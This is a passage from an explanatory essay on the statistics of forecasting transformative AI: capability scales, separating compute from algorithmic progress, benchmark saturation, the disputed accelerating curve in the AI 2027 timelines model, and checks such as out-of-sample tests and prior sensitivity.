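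A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which company's models rank higher. Because the method uses a benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark in half could double its influence.

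### From a capability score to a date

To forecast TAI with such a scale, we have to connect capability to compute and decide how much capability is enough. The simplest connection is a straight line:

C = k × log₁₀ F + a × t + c

F is training compute and t is the number of years since some base year. Ten times as much compute adds k points, better methods add a points a year, and c is a constant. If TAI arrives when capability reaches a threshold C*, the requirement with the methods of year t is:

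log₁₀ R = (C* − c − a × t) / k

Now the requirement follows from quantities that data could in principle determine. The data available so far don't determine them very well, partly because compute and time have risen together. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. If training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, then any k and a with 0.7 × k + a = 14 fit that trend equally well. Here are two such pairs:

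| Points per tenfold compute (k) | Points per year from better methods (a) | Yearly gain if compute grows fivefold | Yearly gain if compute grows 1.3-fold | Years to gain 50 points at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 14 | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 14 | 5.2 | 9.6 |

The two rows fit the past equally well, but once spending slows, their dates are five years apart. To separate k from a, researchers need models of different sizes that came out at about the same time and used the same methods, rather than more frontier models from the same trend. That is why Ho and colleagues estimated their version of k from Meta's Llama families, but the three families gave different estimates, and small open models may not respond to compute in the same way as the largest closed ones.

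Developers haven't published the training compute of the largest closed models of 2026. A Bayesian analysis can treat each missing figure as another unknown with its own prior, which is better than leaving that AI model out or entering a guess as if it were a measurement. Random errors in such guesses tend to make the fit underestimate the effect of compute and therefore overestimate the effect of time.

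OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress, the loss of its models after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that this measure omits post-training and is hard to compare across developers, who use different data and tokenizers. The figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A likelihood based only on pre-training loss would therefore have shown almost no progress at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, although the models became far more capable.

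Missing models can also distort the estimated trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The public models alone are also consistent with one sudden jump and no lasting change in speed, but adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain. Outsiders can't check the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

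Even complete data become less useful as models approach the top of a benchmark. With Epoch's difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI and an assumed noise level of 0.1, a score of 60% implies a capability of about 147, give or take 2 points. A score of 95% implies 159, give or take 4, and 99% implies 167, give or take 10. Ten points is more than eight months of progress at the recent rate. The difficulty of a very hard benchmark is also uncertain until some models do well on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates that difficulty.

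METR's measurements have the same problem at the upper end of their range. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its abilities. Lee concludes that we don't know whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

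The threshold C* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because nobody has observed a transformative system's score. Epoch AI provided limited evidence in November 2026, when it tested six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. If TAI has to be at least as useful as an employee, the threshold must be above these models' scores. Like the absence of TAI, this result gives only a lower limit. Raising the threshold by 40 points delays the forecast date by almost three years if progress continues at 14 points a year, or by nearly eight if it slows to 5.2 points a year.

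Putting people on the scale might help, and researchers tried this in 2026 with nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts. A single number for ability didn't work, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The researchers used four skills instead, but only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs gave different sets of skills until they added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently from the other six, which shifted the estimated dates of AI overtaking people by a few months to several years.

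Better benchmark scores may not translate into useful work at a constant rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the length of tasks AI can complete on real research inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, the threshold on a benchmark scale is higher than one would guess by matching test questions to parts of a job.

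### Curves that agree until today

The data may also fail to determine the shape of the trend. A 2025 dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027* shows how much this can matter. One of the model's methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. One forecaster put that horizon at a month and a half, and another at ten years. The builders split most of their probability between two curves. In one, the horizon doubled at a constant rate, apart from any help AI gives to research. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

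A computational physicist who worked through the code objected to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. This infinite series adds up to 45 months:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45

So the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. When someone reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 *nanoseconds*, the median was still 2035. The critic also pointed out that the model treated both the 15 minutes and the 10% as exact, though the 10% was among the numbers that affected the date most.

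An invented example shows why the data couldn't settle the matter. Suppose that the horizon was one minute two years ago and is 15 minutes today. All three curves below pass through both points:

| Curve | One year ago | In one year | In two years | In three years | Reaches one month of work | Reaches 100 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles every 6.1 months | 3.9 minutes | 58 minutes | 3.8 hours | 15 hours | in 4.8 years | in 10 years |
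| doubled every 7 months until a year ago, every 5.5 since | 3.3 minutes | 69 minutes | 5.2 hours | 24 hours | in 4.3 years | in 8.9 years |
| each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.4 minutes | 104 minutes | 27 hours | 3,300 hours | in 2.5 years | in 3.4 years |

The curves' values for a year ago differ by less than 20%, far less than the error in a typical measurement, but their values for three years from now differ by a factor of more than 200. The effect of the required horizon also depends on the curve's shape. Requiring a century of work instead of a month adds about five years to the date if the doubling time is constant, but less than one year if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

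One of the builders' arguments for acceleration was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. The critic replied that this would make progress look faster than it was when measured by release dates. Suppose the delay fell from seven months to one during the two years in the example. The developers would have had 30 months rather than 24 to get from one minute to 15, so the horizon would have doubled every 7.7 months instead of every 6.1. The builders agreed to drop the argument.

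They also paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but they defended acceleration itself. One of them had given it a probability of 45%, mainly because getting from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than getting from one day to ten. They said that somebody who accepted the rest of the model but was very confident that there was no acceleration should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. They wanted more empirical validation but thought it wasn't feasible yet for a model that includes every important factor, and they considered theirs the least bad model available.

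Data can have little influence on even the best available model. The argument about 100 and 1,000 years is reasonable, but it is a prior about the shape of the curve, and METR's measurements of tasks that take minutes or hours can't test it. One reader complained that if a curve is that sensitive to a parameter chosen by what feels right, you might as well draw the graph by hand. That goes too far, because the builders had described the curve in words and published their code, so the critic could work out its equation and find the problem. They would still have done better to give the curve's shape a probability distribution and show how the date changes with it.

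### Checks on the finished model

Anybody who builds or uses a forecast with an explicit likelihood can check several things before relying on its date:

- Test it on later data. Fit the model to everything before some cutoff, have it predict the next year or two, and score the probabilities it gave to what happened. Ho and colleagues tried this with a cutoff of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and their trend slightly underestimated the following year. A random sample is an easier test. Their capability scores predicted time horizons well (an R² of 0.85), but they had picked the test models at random, so this mostly shows that the method can fill gaps between models it has already seen.
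- Simulate data from the model, both before and after fitting it. Laplace's rule fails the first of these checks because it makes AGI likely by 1966. The accelerating curve fails too, since its formula gives an imaginary number for the time horizon in 2030. After fitting, about 90% of new observations should fall inside the model's 90% intervals. If far fewer do, the model is overconfident.
- Compare it with a plain trend line. A model with separate terms for compute, algorithms and automated research should predict held-out scores better than a steady 14 ECI points a year. The British government's AI Security Institute has a Bayesian framework for analysing AI tests, HiBayES, which UK AISI says includes formal model comparison using information criteria. These reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for extra parameters. A bend in the trend needs particular care. When Ho and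 colleagues looked for accelerations in simulated data that contained none, their procedure still found one 38% of the time.
- Report the date under several priors, and once with the likelihood switched off. Readers can then see how far the data moved the forecast. If the date barely changes when you remove the data, or moves by decades when you replace one reasonable prior with another, the date still comes mainly from the priors.
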